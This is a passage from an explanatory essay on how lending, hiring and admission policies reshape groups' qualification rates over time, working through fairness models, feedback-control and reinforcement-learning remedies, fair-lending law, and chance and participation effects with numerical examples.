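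Over-acceptance changes only Barton's treatment, so any equality it achieves is at Ashby's higher level. If that happens, the institution does at least as well in the long run as it would have without the constraint. It may earn more if the gap would have closed slowly anyway and over-acceptance closes it sooner. But over-acceptance may not close the gap. Barton could get stuck below Ashby, as in the patronizing equilibrium, and over-acceptance can even prevent the two from becoming equal when they otherwise would have.

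Mouzannar and colleagues connect this to a long dispute about affirmative action in American universities. The "mismatch hypothesis" is that admitting students who are not ready reduces the number who end up qualified. Others argue that admission trains people who would otherwise go untrained. Either side can be right in Mouzannar and colleagues' model, depending on whether over-acceptance brings the groups' qualification rates closer together.

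Their results are more encouraging than those of Zhang and colleagues largely because both groups respond to decisions in the same way. When the transition probabilities differ between the groups, the disadvantaged group remains behind even if parity narrows the gap (Theorem 4). The results also depend on the assumption that the institution can see who is qualified, since a bank that relies on scores makes different mistakes in each town.

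### Fines that are too small, or just large enough to do harm

A regulator might fine an institution for unequal acceptance rates instead of requiring exact parity. *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications* models an institution that maximises

value of the people selected − λ × penalty(difference in selection rates)

where λ sets the size of the fine. If everyone in both groups has the same chances of moving between levels of qualification, and every such move is possible, the groups become equal without any fine. A positive fine can prevent this.

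In the paper's example, each person has a qualification of −2, −1 or +2, which is also their value to the institution if selected. The two groups are equal in size. At first, 60 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B are at +2, and 10 per cent of each group are at −1. The institution is fined λ times the difference in selection rates. If λ is below 0.5, it ignores the fine and selects only people at +2, and the groups gradually become equal. If λ is between 0.5 and 1, the institution does best by also selecting people at −1 from group B, which reduces the fine. Being selected makes those people more likely to fall to −2 and less likely to rise to +2. The fine therefore harms the group it is meant to help, and the difference in selection rates ends up larger than at the start. If λ is above 1, the institution selects equally from both groups.

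A moderate fine can thus be worse than either a small or a large one. If the fine grows with the square of the difference, the incentive to reduce the difference vanishes as the difference approaches zero, so no finite fine can produce exact parity.

The damage in the example comes from selection making people less qualified. Suppose instead that people move at most one level at a time, and that selection makes a rise more likely and a fall less likely. The paper proves that the groups are then equal in the only state where the population can settle, whatever the fine. This doesn't prove that the population will reach that state, but it did in all 100 simulations that met these conditions. The simulations used grades from a dataset of American law students and invented responses. When the responses were completely random, 7 of 20 simulations ended with a larger difference in selection than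 they started with. The groups also converge under any fine if people move between levels often enough, meaning that every possible change of level is more than half as likely as it would be if people were equally likely to end up at every level.

### When the fairer policy is better for both sides

In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask when giving more weight to fairness leaves a bank with both a lower loss and a fairer result. They also wrote the earlier paper on selective labels. Here they reuse the one-round lending model of the 2018 paper, but they judge each policy on the population it creates instead of the one it was designed for.

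Their argument begins at the bank's break-even point. An applicant with exactly a 75 per cent chance of repaying earns the bank nothing on average. Suppose that repaying this loan raises the applicant's chance of repaying the next one to 80 per cent. The second loan then earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 on average, and the applicant has a 75 per cent chance of reaching it. By lending now the bank can expect 15 later. An applicant who defaults does not cancel this gain, because the bank can refuse them next time. In symbols, for a bank that counts only the loans it makes,

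expected later gain = loss on a default × (chance of repaying after a success − break-even chance)

which is positive whenever repayment improves the borrower's prospects. A myopic bank misses this gain. A little pressure towards fairness makes it lend to people just below the break-even point, where the immediate cost is small.

The result also depends on how the bank defines fairness. Under what Valdrighi and colleagues call the Rawlsian version, the bank tries to reduce the loss of whichever group does worst, and never approves fewer people in either group. The later gain is then enough for some fairer policy to beat ignoring fairness. Under the egalitarian version, the bank tries to equalize the groups' losses, which it can also do by refusing good applicants from the advantaged group. The fairer policy then beats ignoring fairness only if the gain in one group outweighs the loss in the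 other and the disadvantaged group does not overtake the advantaged one.

Their experiments with the American credit data show both outcomes. Under the Rawlsian version, for every small weight on fairness, some larger weight was better for at least one side and worse for neither. When repayment added 75 points and default subtracted 150, as in the 2018 paper, the smallest weight without this drawback lowered the threshold for Black applicants from about 655 to 580 and left the one for white applicants unchanged. Under the egalitarian version, the bank also raised the threshold for white applicants, who are the large majority, and its later loss was lowest when it gave fairness no weight.

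This is consistent with the finding that demographic parity can harm borrowers. A modest push toward parity moves the bank's lending into the range where a loan still helps the borrower, while full parity can move it well past that range. The comparison somewhat favours the fairer policies, because it counts the bank's results only after the population has changed, leaving out its losses on the first round of extra loans, and because the experiments on credit data just described assume that a refusal lowers a person's score by 50 points. It also measures fairness by the refusal rate, so a policy can be better for "both sides" without making qualification rates more equal.

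In one experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repayment never raised a score and that a default lowered it by 150 points. Giving fairness more weight led to more loans to Black applicants, but also to more defaults, and their average chance of repayment was lower afterwards. A bank that measured its success by accuracy still appeared to improve, because accuracy counts refusing a good borrower as a mistake and there were fewer good borrowers left to refuse. A bank that counted only the profits and losses on its loans saw no improvement.

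## Can a decision-maker steer the rates together, and at what price?

Demographic parity and equal opportunity are rules about a bank's decisions, and they affect qualification rates only as a side effect. A bank could instead choose its thresholds for their effect on the rates, or someone could help people qualify without changing the thresholds. Which approach works depends on how people respond, and all of them have drawbacks.

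### Leniency for everyone

The least controversial step is to relax the threshold for everybody for a while, which Raab and Liu call a universal subsidy. Suppose the bank in Ashby and Barton starts accepting scores 0.1 lower than is profitable. With the payoffs used earlier for imitation, easier loans favour unqualified people, so both towns decline until the average is about 71 per cent. Ashby is then at 87.7 per cent and Barton at 54.4, and the gap has grown from 30 points to 33. (If two equal-sized groups averaged less than 50 per cent, the same leniency would narrow the gap while it lasted.)

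When the subsidy ends, the towns go back to 90 and 60 per cent. Raab and Liu prove in their Theorem 14 that small changes fade in this way, and suggest that a large one might have a lasting effect. Their equations seem to rule that out unless the temporary change stops the average from returning to 75 per cent, for example by pushing it below the unstable average of 17 per cent. If the average does return to 75 per cent, the ratio of the towns' odds is still 6, because a shared threshold cannot change it, and only rates of 90 and 60 per cent fit both figures.

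### Separate thresholds and small nudges

To change the ratio of the odds, the bank has to treat the groups differently. It could set the most profitable threshold for each group. In Raab and Liu's main simulation, this closes the gap because each group's qualification rate settles at about 43 per cent, the only stable rate.

Raab and Liu's own proposal, feedback control, keeps the overall rate where it is and adjusts each group's threshold in proportion to the current gap. For two groups that make up shares μ₁ and μ₂ of the population, with a gap of δ = s₁ − s₂, their Theorem 18 gives

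change in group 1's threshold = −ε × μ₂ × δ / [s₁(1 − s₁)]

change in group 2's threshold = +ε × μ₁ × δ / [s₂(1 − s₂)]

where ε is a small positive number that sets the strength of the intervention. If group 1 is ahead, δ is positive, so the bank lowers the bar for group 1 and raises it for group 2.

Making loans harder to get for the group that is behind narrows the gap here, counterintuitive as that is, because of the same payoffs that sustain the gap. In the simulation, getting a loan is worth an extra 5.4 to an unqualified person and only 0.5 to a qualified one. A stricter threshold therefore hurts the unqualified more, so qualifying becomes the better strategy in group 2 and people there copy it. In group 1 the reverse happens.

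The rest of the formula allows for how quickly each group responds. Near the stable equilibrium,

change in s_g ≈ k × s_g(1 − s_g) × change in threshold

The factor s_g(1 − s_g) comes from the copying equation, and k measures how much a higher threshold improves the payoff of qualified people relative to unqualified people, as a fraction of the average payoff. Feedback control cancels this factor by dividing by it, so the qualification rate changes by −kεμ₂δ in group 1 and +kεμ₁δ in group 2. Weighted by group size, these changes sum to zero, so the overall rate stays the same while the gap shrinks by the fraction kε.

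Take the two equal-sized groups that came to rest at 59 and 27 per cent in the earlier example. The shared threshold is about 0.03 and k is about 1.24. With ε = 0.1, the changes are

group 1: −0.1 × 0.5 × 0.32 / (0.59 × 0.41) = −0.066

group 2: +0.1 × 0.5 × 0.32 / (0.27 × 0.73) = +0.081

One round later the rates are 57 and 29 per cent, and the gap has fallen from 32 points to 28. If the bank keeps updating its thresholds, the gap halves about every five rounds until both groups reach 43 per cent. The table compares this with the alternatives. Each pair of figures gives group 1 first.

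| Policy | Thresholds | Qualified accepted | Unqualified accepted | Rates after one round | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared threshold | 0.03 for both | 83% in both | 15% in both | 59% and 27% | 32 |
| Feedback control | −0.04 and 0.11 | 85% and 81% | 17% and 13% | 57% and 29% | 28 |
| Feedback control with general loosening | −0.12 and 0.03 | 87% and 83% | 19% and 15% | 55% and 27% | 28 |
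| Separate profitable thresholds | −0.29 and 0.39 | 90% and 73% | 24% and 8% | 50% and 37% | 13 |

Feedback control violates equalised odds by a few percentage points, far less than separate thresholds do. Both policies raise the approval threshold for group 2, so they differ mainly in speed. In the first round, feedback control refuses about 6 more good borrowers per 1,000 people in group 2 than the shared threshold would, and separate thresholds refuse 28 more. Over the full transition, however, each policy refuses roughly 50 more, because moving the group's qualification rate the same distance takes about the same total strictness, whether the bank applies it at once or gradually. Both policies also widen the approval gap at first, from 22 points to 25 under feedback control.

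The third row shows the general loosening that Raab and Liu suggest to protect good borrowers. The bank lowers both thresholds by a further 0.081, which returns group 2 to the shared threshold. Group 2 then has no extra reason to qualify and stays at 27 per cent, so in the first round the gap closes only because group 1's qualification rate falls. Group 2's rate rises later, when the fall in the overall rate makes the bank raise its underlying threshold. If the bank withdraws the loosening as the gap closes, both groups still end at 43 per cent, but fewer people are qualified along the way and the bank earns less.

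Separate thresholds carry a risk that feedback control avoids. With the payoffs used for Ashby and Barton, a qualification rate that falls below about 17 per cent keeps falling. A town at 15 per cent with its own threshold would therefore end up with almost nobody qualified. Sharing a threshold with an equal-sized town at 90 per cent would prevent this, because the bank would respond to their average rate of 52.5 per cent.

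Feedback control has its own weakness: it backfires if the decision-maker gets the sign wrong. The number k is positive only where a stricter bar encourages people to qualify. In one of Raab and Liu's additional simulations, the only interior equilibrium is unstable and a stricter bar discourages people, so they make ε negative. A bank that used the wrong sign would widen the gap and refuse more good borrowers. The formula needs only the sizes of the groups and their qualification rates, but its sign depends on payoffs that the bank cannot learn from its own loan records.

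### When the bar has to come down

The transition model shows how easily an adjustment can leave a larger gap than the shared threshold would. In the earlier example, a loan raised everyone's chance of being qualified in the next round by 30 percentage points. If the groups with qualification rates of 59 and 27 per cent responded that way, the gap after one round would be 22.5 points under the shared threshold and 23.6 under Raab and Liu's adjustment. In that case, the way to help the group that is behind would be to lend to more of its members.

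Zhang and colleagues first consider a decision-maker that must satisfy a fairness constraint in every round, perhaps to avoid lawsuits. According to their Proposition 1, it can raise both groups' final qualification rates by choosing fair thresholds that are less profitable today. These thresholds should be lower than the most profitable fair ones if approval helps people, and higher if approval reduces effort.

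The bank may even earn more this way. When Ashby and Barton had the same transition probabilities, both towns ended with 30 per cent of applicants qualified if the bank reset its threshold every round, and 50 per cent if it kept the threshold at 0. The patient bank eventually earns about 18,000 a round from each town of 1,000 applicants, while the myopic one earns between 10,000 and 11,000. The myopic bank sets the more profitable threshold given its current applicants, but its earlier choices left fewer of them qualified.

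If the bank may use different thresholds, the next question is which rates it can reach. The earlier condition for a town's rate to be at rest can be rewritten as

(1 − s) / s = (1 − stay) / join

The left-hand side is the odds against being qualified. The threshold can move "stay" only between T₁₀ and T₁₁, and "join" only between T₀₀ and T₀₁. When acceptance helps everyone, the odds against being qualified must therefore lie between (1 − T₁₁)/T₀₁, which the town approaches if the bank accepts everybody, and (1 − T₁₀)/T₀₀, which it approaches if the bank refuses everybody. Proposition 2 says that thresholds can equalise two groups if their intervals overlap and that no thresholds can if they do not. (The proposition as printed places the qualification rate itself in the interval, but the paper's equation for the dynamics shows that the interval contains the odds against being qualified.)

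Take the version of the example in which Barton's qualified people are 10 points less likely to stay qualified.

| | Odds against being qualified | Possible qualification rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 0.25 to 4 | 80% down to 20% |
| Barton | 0.5 to 5 | 67% down to 17% |

The bank can equalise the towns' qualification rates at any level between 20 and 67 per cent. To hold both at 50 per cent, it would use a threshold of 0 in Ashby and about −0.69 in Barton, where it would accept 95 per cent of qualified applicants and 38 per cent of unqualified ones. It would lose about 9,000 a round in Barton, half of what it earned in Ashby. It would have to keep taking this loss, because Barton would start to fall behind again as soon as it stopped. Under imitation, by contrast, the adjustments made by feedback control shrink to zero as the gap closes.

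Now suppose life in Barton is much harder. Among qualified people, 50 per cent stay qualified after a loan and 40 per cent after a refusal. Among unqualified people, 10 per cent become qualified after a loan and 5 per cent after a refusal. Barton's rate then cannot exceed 17 per cent. The bank could not close the gap even if it lent to everybody in Barton and nobody in Ashby.

### Helping people to qualify

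For such cases, Zhang and colleagues propose changing the transition probabilities themselves by supporting people after the decision. According to their Proposition 3, raising any of a group's four probabilities raises its final qualification rate. They cite research on group lending, in which training and good leadership among borrowers improved repayment. If advice for borrowers in Barton raised an unqualified borrower's chance of becoming qualified from 10 to 30 per cent, the highest rate the town could reach would rise from 17 to 37.5 per cent. Barton's range would then overlap with Ashby's, so the decision-maker could equalise the two rates by choosing suitable thresholds. The proposition does not guarantee that support alone will make the rates equal, and supporting both towns might leave the gap unchanged.

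In their investment model, Liu and colleagues study a subsidy that comes before the decision and reduces what people must pay or give up to qualify. They prove that if the subsidy lowers this burden across its whole range, a new equilibrium exists with a higher qualification rate, even when the institution cannot classify people perfectly. That equilibrium may be unstable, so the population may not reach it. If some rule classifies a group almost perfectly, they also prove that a large enough subsidy takes the group to a rate at least as high as before from any starting point that is not too extreme.

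In the earlier example, costs of up to 1,500 kept Barton at 60 per cent. If a public fund paid a third of everyone's costs there, Barton would match Ashby's 90 per cent in the next round. The fund would pay an average of 225 to each of the 900 people who qualified, or about 200,000 a round. The bank's profit in Barton would rise by only 66,000, from 12,000 to 78,000, so the bank would not pay for the scheme by itself. Much of the money would go to people who would have qualified anyway. But nobody in Ashby would lose anything, and the bank could treat both towns alike throughout.

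Where no single rule suits both groups, a subsidy for one can lead the institution to adopt the rule that fits that group, which lowers the other group's rate. Liu and colleagues saw a related effect in simulations with American credit scores, where they varied the average cost of qualifying for Black borrowers and kept it at 0.6 for everyone else. Lower costs raised the Black group's final rate under both shared and separate rules, but very large subsidies reduced other groups' rates. When the average cost fell below 0.35, the Black group's final rate fell too. With separate rules and an average cost of 0.30, its rate cycled instead of settling.

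When the features cause the problem, separate rules can require less sacrifice than other remedies. In the example with the written and practical tests, an employer with a separate line for each town would make no mistakes, and both towns would reach 80 per cent. Liu and colleagues prove that whenever a perfect rule exists for each group, separate rules leave no group worse off than any shared rule would.

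The guarantee requires perfect rules, which real institutions don't have. In simulations with Asian and Hispanic borrowers, when one group's initial qualification rate was too low or too high, separate rules left that group far less qualified than a shared rule did. Separate standards are also a problem in Coate and Loury's model, where they keep the qualification rates of two identical groups unequal. Separate rules can therefore close the gap when people imitate others but cause it when people respond to incentives.

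### Learning the response, or assuming it

If the right policy depends so much on how people respond, a decision-maker might try to learn the response from experience. Yin, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, observes the results and gradually favours the actions that lead to better totals over many rounds. The program has to

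maximise the expected sum of (1 − loss) over H rounds

subject to: the expected sum of (1 − disparity) over H rounds is at least c

The disparity can be defined as the gap in qualification rates. A myopic classifier cannot optimize for this gap, because today's decisions cannot change today's rates. A program that counts future rounds can trade a worse result now for a better population later.

Yin and colleagues' algorithm, L-UCBFair, works in K episodes of H rounds each. They compare it with the best policy that meets the constraint, and prove that with high probability two totals grow no faster than roughly

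H² × √(d³K)

The two totals are the extra loss and the amount by which the program has missed the fairness target. Here d is the number of features that the algorithm uses to describe the situation. Since the totals grow with the square root of K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks, and halving the bound on that average takes four times as many episodes. Any single episode may still be unfair, and the early ones probably will be.

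The proof assumes that the dynamics do not change over time and that the probability of each next state is linear in the d features. It also assumes that the program can fully observe the population's state, that similar actions have similar effects, and that some policy meets the fairness target by some margin. Because real populations may not satisfy these assumptions, Yin and colleagues also tested R-TD3, a deep-learning method with no guarantees. It minimises a weighted sum of loss and disparity, and the weight on disparity rises steadily until the method minimises disparity alone in the last round.

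The tests used two simulated groups whose members imitate one another, as in Raab and Liu's model. In one test, the features came from the Adult income data, and the goal was to accept as many qualified people as possible while limiting differences in acceptance rates. Myopic policies drove the groups' qualification rates apart, and under one of these policies violations of demographic parity grew over time. Both learning programs led the two groups to high qualification rates. In a purely synthetic population where generous lending discouraged people from qualifying, L-UCBFair gained less than it could have at the start but did better over 100 rounds. When the target was equal qualification rates, both programs steered the groups to equality, and R-TD3 had the lower loss.

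These results show that a program can learn to give up short-term gains for better long-term results without being given a model of how people respond, but they are less encouraging about using one on a real town. L-UCBFair needed many episodes, each starting with a fresh population, whereas a bank cannot return Barton to its starting point after a failed experiment. The high rates also partly reflect the chosen goal, because a program scored on how many qualified people it accepts can raise its score by making more people qualified. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can truly validate such methods without trying them on actual people, and that the temporary unfairness may be hard to justify to those who bear it.

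Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023), in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, avoid experimenting on the public by estimating the dynamics first. The decision-maker describes the fair state it wants, such as equal repayment rates or equal distributions of credit scores, and a computer searches for one fixed policy that leads there:

minimise J(μ, π) subject to C(μ, π) ≥ 0 and the conditions for convergence

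Here π is the policy, μ is each group's long-run distribution of scores under that policy, J is a goal such as minimising the bank's losses, and C contains the fairness limits. The conditions for convergence are that people can eventually move from any score to any other and that the population does not get stuck in a fixed cycle. If a policy meets them, each group's long-run distribution does not depend on its starting distribution.

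Rateike and colleagues tested this on the American credit data, with scores sorted into four bins and assumed rules for how scores change. A policy designed for profit and equal opportunity reached the same final state from 10 random starting points. A second policy maximised the share of people able to repay, provided the lender did not lose money in the long run. In one version of the simulation, the second policy came closer to equal opportunity than the first for about 40 rounds and then became highly unfair, so a regulator relying on a short trial would have chosen the wrong policy.

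The guarantee that the starting point does not matter rests on the assumption that each person's next score depends on their own score, group, repayment and loan decision, but not on their neighbours. If people imitate their neighbours, the assumption fails, and the line of unequal states in Raab and Liu's model shows that the starting point can then have a permanent effect. Planning is quicker and safer than learning by trial if the assumed dynamics are right, but a fixed policy includes no way to detect that they are wrong. When no policy satisfies the conditions, as with Barton's 17 per cent ceiling, the planner at least learns that changing lending decisions won't be enough.

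### What the law allows

Most of the threshold remedies require a decision-maker to deliberately treat groups differently, which American law often forbids when the groups are defined by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate against applicants on grounds that include race, religion, national origin and sex. A borrower's town is not in itself a protected characteristic, but a lender that deliberately used it as a stand-in for race would face the same objection. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act explicitly forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Raising the threshold for a less qualified racial group, as feedback control might require, would be especially hard to defend.

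Lending law has allowed some programmes that favour disadvantaged groups, known as special purpose credit programs. In 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) narrowed this allowance by amending the regulation that implements the credit act. The CFPB's summary of the final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, describes the changes as clarifying lenders' obligations. According to the law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who can join such a programme. In August, seven federal agencies also withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged these programmes, as Volkova (2026) reported in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*.

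The same rule removed a source of legal pressure on lenders that use shared classifiers. As the National Consumer Law Center explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, disparate-impact liability covers practices that look neutral but harm people in a protected group. A single threshold that approves far fewer members of one race could raise this issue. Since July 21, 2026, however, the regulation has stated that the credit act does not include this kind of liability. American lenders therefore have less reason to worry about a shared threshold that preserves a gap, and more about a programme designed to close it.

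The legal position could change again. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*), and the National Consumer Law Center describes another case in Washington aimed at overturning it. Under Title VII, by contrast, disparate-impact liability is in the statute itself, so an agency cannot remove it by changing a regulation. Neither American law requires a lender or employer to consider how its decisions will affect the qualifications of the next round of applicants. Subsidies and training open to everyone in a poor town avoid most of these legal problems because they do not depend on anyone's race or sex.

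The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. If such a system keeps learning after its release, its developers must reduce the risk of feedback loops in which biased outputs distort its future inputs. This duty fits a bank that retrains on data distorted by its own refusals, but it fits Ashby and Barton less well, because the gap there can last even when the bank's data are accurate. The Act sets no rule on group-specific thresholds, which it leaves to discrimination law.

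## Can equality, once reached, come undone?

Suppose Ashby and Barton both reach a qualification rate of 75 per cent, and then a factory closes and Barton's rate falls to 65. Whether the towns become equal again depends on what one round of decisions and responses does to a small gap between them:

next gap ≈ m × present gap

If m is between −1 and 1, the gap shrinks and equality is self-repairing. If m is exactly 1, equality is neutral. It lasts until something disturbs it, and then the new gap persists. If m is greater than 1, equality is fragile, because even a tiny gap grows.

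With a shared classifier and group-independent features, equality repairs itself in the investment model of Liu and colleagues, where m is 0 if both towns face the same costs. It also does so in the transition model of Zhang and colleagues if the towns have the same transition probabilities (m was about 0.7 in the earlier example), and in the model of Mouzannar and colleagues if the institution practises under-acceptance. In Raab and Liu's imitation model, equality is neutral because a shared threshold preserves the ratio of the towns' odds. After the factory closed, the towns would settle at about 79 and 71 per cent unless the bank used feedback control, which makes equality self-repairing. Equality is fragile in Liu and colleagues' example with two tests, where a two-point lead grows into a permanent 40-point gap.

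In Coate and Loury's model under separate standards, equality recovers from small shocks but not large ones. In the example with three test results, Barton's qualification rate returns to 90 per cent after any drop that leaves it above two-thirds. After a larger drop, it settles at 60 per cent.

### Chance and scarce places

In these models, the towns are so large that luck averages out. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, study how luck affects two groups that start out identical. In their example, a college has places for a share α of the population, where α is less than half. Each group has N people, each either qualified (a high type) or unqualified (a low type).

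The college knows everyone's type and admits high types first. If there are more high types than places, each group gets places in proportion to its number of high types. If there are fewer, all high types get in and the groups share the remaining places in proportion to their numbers of low types. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only non-random rule that fills every place, always prefers high types and satisfies equalised odds.

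Anyone who attends becomes or remains a high type with probability p. A high type whom the college refuses remains one with a much smaller probability q, and a low type whom it refuses stays low. The next generation inherits these types and the college chooses again. When there are places to spare, the average result for group A is

next x_A = p × [x_A + (1 − x_A) × (2α − x_A − x_B) / (2 − x_A − x_B)]

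where x_A and x_B are the groups' qualification rates and the fraction is a low type's chance of a place. Group B follows the same equation with the letters swapped. From any starting point, both groups' average rates converge on αp. If the college has places for 30 per cent of people and p is 0.9, that is 27 per cent. Near this point,

m = p(1 − α) / (1 − αp)

which is about 0.86 in the example, so a gap halves roughly every five generations. Equality therefore repairs itself on average, but luck keeps disturbing it. In a typical generation, chance moves the gap by about

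√[2αp(1 − p) / N]

or 2.3 percentage points for groups of 100 and 0.7 for groups of 1,000. Because earlier disturbances take time to fade, the gap at any moment is typically about twice as large, at 4.6 and 1.5 points.

Chance would produce larger gaps where equality is neutral. Suppose chance moves the gap by 1 point in a typical round. If m is 0.86, the gap stays around 2 points. If m is 1, as under imitation, nothing shrinks the gap, and after 100 rounds it is typically around 10 points. Two towns whose residents learn only from their neighbours could therefore become unequal by chance, even if no factory closes.

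Scarcity makes the disturbances larger relative to the number of people who qualify. Pokharel and colleagues simulated 100 generations with 100 people in each group and places for a tenth of the population. The largest gap averaged around 10 points, although only about 9 per cent of people were qualified on average. With 10 people in each group, nearly all the high types at times belonged to one group.

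Pokharel and colleagues conclude that fairness has no final state, because gaps always reappear. They acknowledge that chance alone matters little for university admissions, where populations are large, and more for promotions within a firm or fellowships with few recipients. Their conclusion is right about exact equality, but a small gap that favours each group in turn gives less cause for complaint than one that always favours the same group, at least if no group stays ahead for most of a person's life.

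It may well last that long, since each round is a generation. In simulations where the groups started at 90 and 10 per cent, raising p from 0.7 to 0.96 made the return to near-equality take almost seven times as long, because a more effective college makes success depend more on who got in, and the group that is ahead gets more places. Pokharel and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the delay. For groups of 65,000 with the same starting rates, p at 0.9, q at 0.4 and places for 30 per cent, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that the gap is at most 5 points after 57 generations. The simulated groups got there sooner, and the limit was generally no more than five times the simulated time.

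### When the leading group has an advantage

In a second version of the model, belonging to the group with more high types helps people whom the college refuses, perhaps because successful members recommend them for jobs. The model adds this "affinity advantage", ε, to the chance that a refused member of that group is a high type in the next generation, whatever their current type. Refused members of the other group get nothing extra.

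The table shows where the groups end up on average, according to the model's equations, with p at 0.9 and q at 0.

| Places, as share of population | Affinity advantage | Qualified in leading group | Qualified in other group | Leading group's share of places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | None | 27% | 27% | 50% |
| 30% | 1 point | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| 30% | 3 points | 35% | 20% | 62% |
| 30% | 10 points | 52% | 7% | 87% |
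| 30% | 15 points | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 3 points | 20% | 0% | 100% |
| 40% | 3 points | 42% | 31% | 57% |

This can happen even if neither group starts ahead. If both groups are at 27 per cent and one gains a single extra high type by chance, a 3-point advantage applies to the 70 per cent of its members whom the college refuses, so its qualification rate rises by about 2 points in the next generation. The group then wins more places, which helps it keep the lead.

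The trailing group disappears from the college altogether when the advantage reaches

ε = 2α(1 − p) / (1 − 2α)

With p at 0.9, this is 2.5 points when the college has places for 10 per cent of people, 15 points at 30 per cent, and 40 points at 40 per cent. Expanding the college therefore makes total exclusion much less likely. It also narrows the gap that a given advantage produces, as the 3-point rows show, and speeds up the return to equality when there is no advantage. But it doesn't remove the gap while the advantage lasts.

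Large groups are less likely to drift far apart by chance, but once one is ahead, chance is also less likely to reverse its lead. In groups of 100, chance alone typically produces a gap of nearly 5 points, about the same as the gap that a 1-point advantage sustains, so the lead could switch between groups from time to time. In groups of 10,000, the first small lead would probably last.

Pokharel and colleagues find that any affinity advantage, however small, creates a permanent gap. This depends on their assumption that the leading group gets the full advantage even if it leads by only one person. If the advantage instead grew in proportion to the lead, and there were places for 30 per cent of people, the groups would still return to equality as long as a 10-point lead brought an advantage of less than about 2 points. The advantage of having successful friends seems more likely to grow with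 their number than to appear all at once, so weak network effects may be less dangerous than they are in the model.

Pokharel and colleagues also simulated a continuous range of abilities, keeping the all-or-nothing advantage. Each group had 500 people, and the college admitted those with the highest ability. Attending raised ability by 1 on average, equal to its initial standard deviation, and children inherited their parents' ability with some random variation. Without an affinity advantage, each group had about half the places after 500 generations. When members of the leading group who were refused places gained 0.06 in ability on average, that group took about 60 per cent of places, and with gains of 0.24 or more it often took over 70 per cent. Adding places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

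### People who stop applying

The bank can also undo equality by discouraging people from applying. Raab and Liu rule this out by assuming that everyone applies. In the transition example where loans help people, both towns' qualification rates settle at 50 per cent if the bank keeps its threshold at 0. If a fifth of Barton's residents, qualified and unqualified alike, then stopped applying, they would lose the help that a loan brings, and Barton's rate would fall to about 41 per cent. The bank would still satisfy equalised odds among those who applied.

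*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows how equality can be fragile when users leave a service, such as speech recognition, that works badly for them. In its simplest example, a service must choose one number for everybody. Half its users want −1 and half want +1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the service's number and the one they want. The service minimises the average loss by choosing 0, which gives everyone a loss of 1. In each round, a user with loss R stays with probability e^(−R), and equal numbers of new users join from each group.

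If one group becomes slightly larger, the best number for the average user moves towards that group, more of its members stay, and more of the other group leave. Near equality, the difference in size is multiplied by

m = 3/e ≈ 1.10

in each round. Eventually the service suits only one group. Hashimoto and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated classification task that began with 1,000 users in each group and similar accuracy for both. After 500 rounds, random fluctuations had grown until one group had almost no users left. Their remedy is to give more weight to the users with the highest losses, which limits how badly the service can treat any sufficiently large group, even if nobody records who belongs to it.

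*Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) likewise finds that differences in representation can grow under fairly mild conditions. It recommends choosing a fairness rule that suits how people decide whether to keep taking part, which requires knowing something about those decisions.

Raab, Boczar and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Participation via Sequential Policies*, try to manage with less knowledge. (This is the same Raab as in Raab and Liu.) They measure fairness by how similar the groups' participation rates are. If a_g is the quality of service that group g receives, and ρ_g is the share of the group that takes part, the firm should

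maximise the sum of a_g × ρ_g, while keeping the variance of ρ_g across groups below a limit

A group's participation rate rises with the quality of service it receives. A myopic firm treats the current rates as fixed, so it improves the service for groups that already take part, at the expense of those that don't.

In one of their examples, service quality runs from 0 to 1, and the squares of the qualities a firm offers two groups can add up to at most 1. If a group receives quality a, the share of it that participates is 1/(1 + e^(−20(a − 0.62))), so equal quality of 0.71 attracts 85 per cent of each group. Suppose the rates shift to 88 and 82 per cent, and the firm then chooses the best service for its current users in every round. The rates become 91 and 77 per cent, then 94 and 64, then 98 and 23, and after that the second group is gone. The firm also loses, as the value of its service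 per potential user falls from 0.60 to 0.50.

Raab and colleagues propose an algorithm that takes people's responses into account. While participation is too unequal, each policy change must aim to remove a set fraction of the excess inequality, and within that limit the algorithm improves the firm's own objective. The firm only has to know how small changes in its policy would affect participation, which it could estimate by trying slightly different policies on different people. Raab and colleagues prove that with small enough steps the algorithm reaches a fair policy that no small change can improve without making it unfair. It reached such a policy in all their experiments, while the two myopic methods rarely did.

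These experiments used census records and film preferences, but with invented participation curves. In one run with three groups, inequality rose for a while before it fell, and Raab and colleagues warn that large violations could last for many rounds. Equal participation also does not mean that the people who take part are equally qualified.

Feedback can increase participation as well as reduce it. In *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection With Positive Reinforcement*, Puranik, Guldogan and colleagues (2024) discuss the hypothesis that slightly favouring applicants from an under-represented group encourages more of its members to apply in later rounds.

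### A target that stops mattering

Palit and colleagues include withdrawal in their lending simulator, Eutopia, which has 12,000 men and 12,000 women. Starting wealth comes from the Adult income data, and men begin about $13,000 richer on average. Each person has a fixed chance of defaulting, between 5 and 25 per cent, distributed identically among men and women. The two groups are therefore equally good borrowers throughout, and any gap that opens between them must come from something other than default risk.

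A borrower who repays becomes richer. The rate at which group g applies for loans is

λ_g = f(relative wealth of g) + 0.3 × Σ e^(−2 × time since approval)

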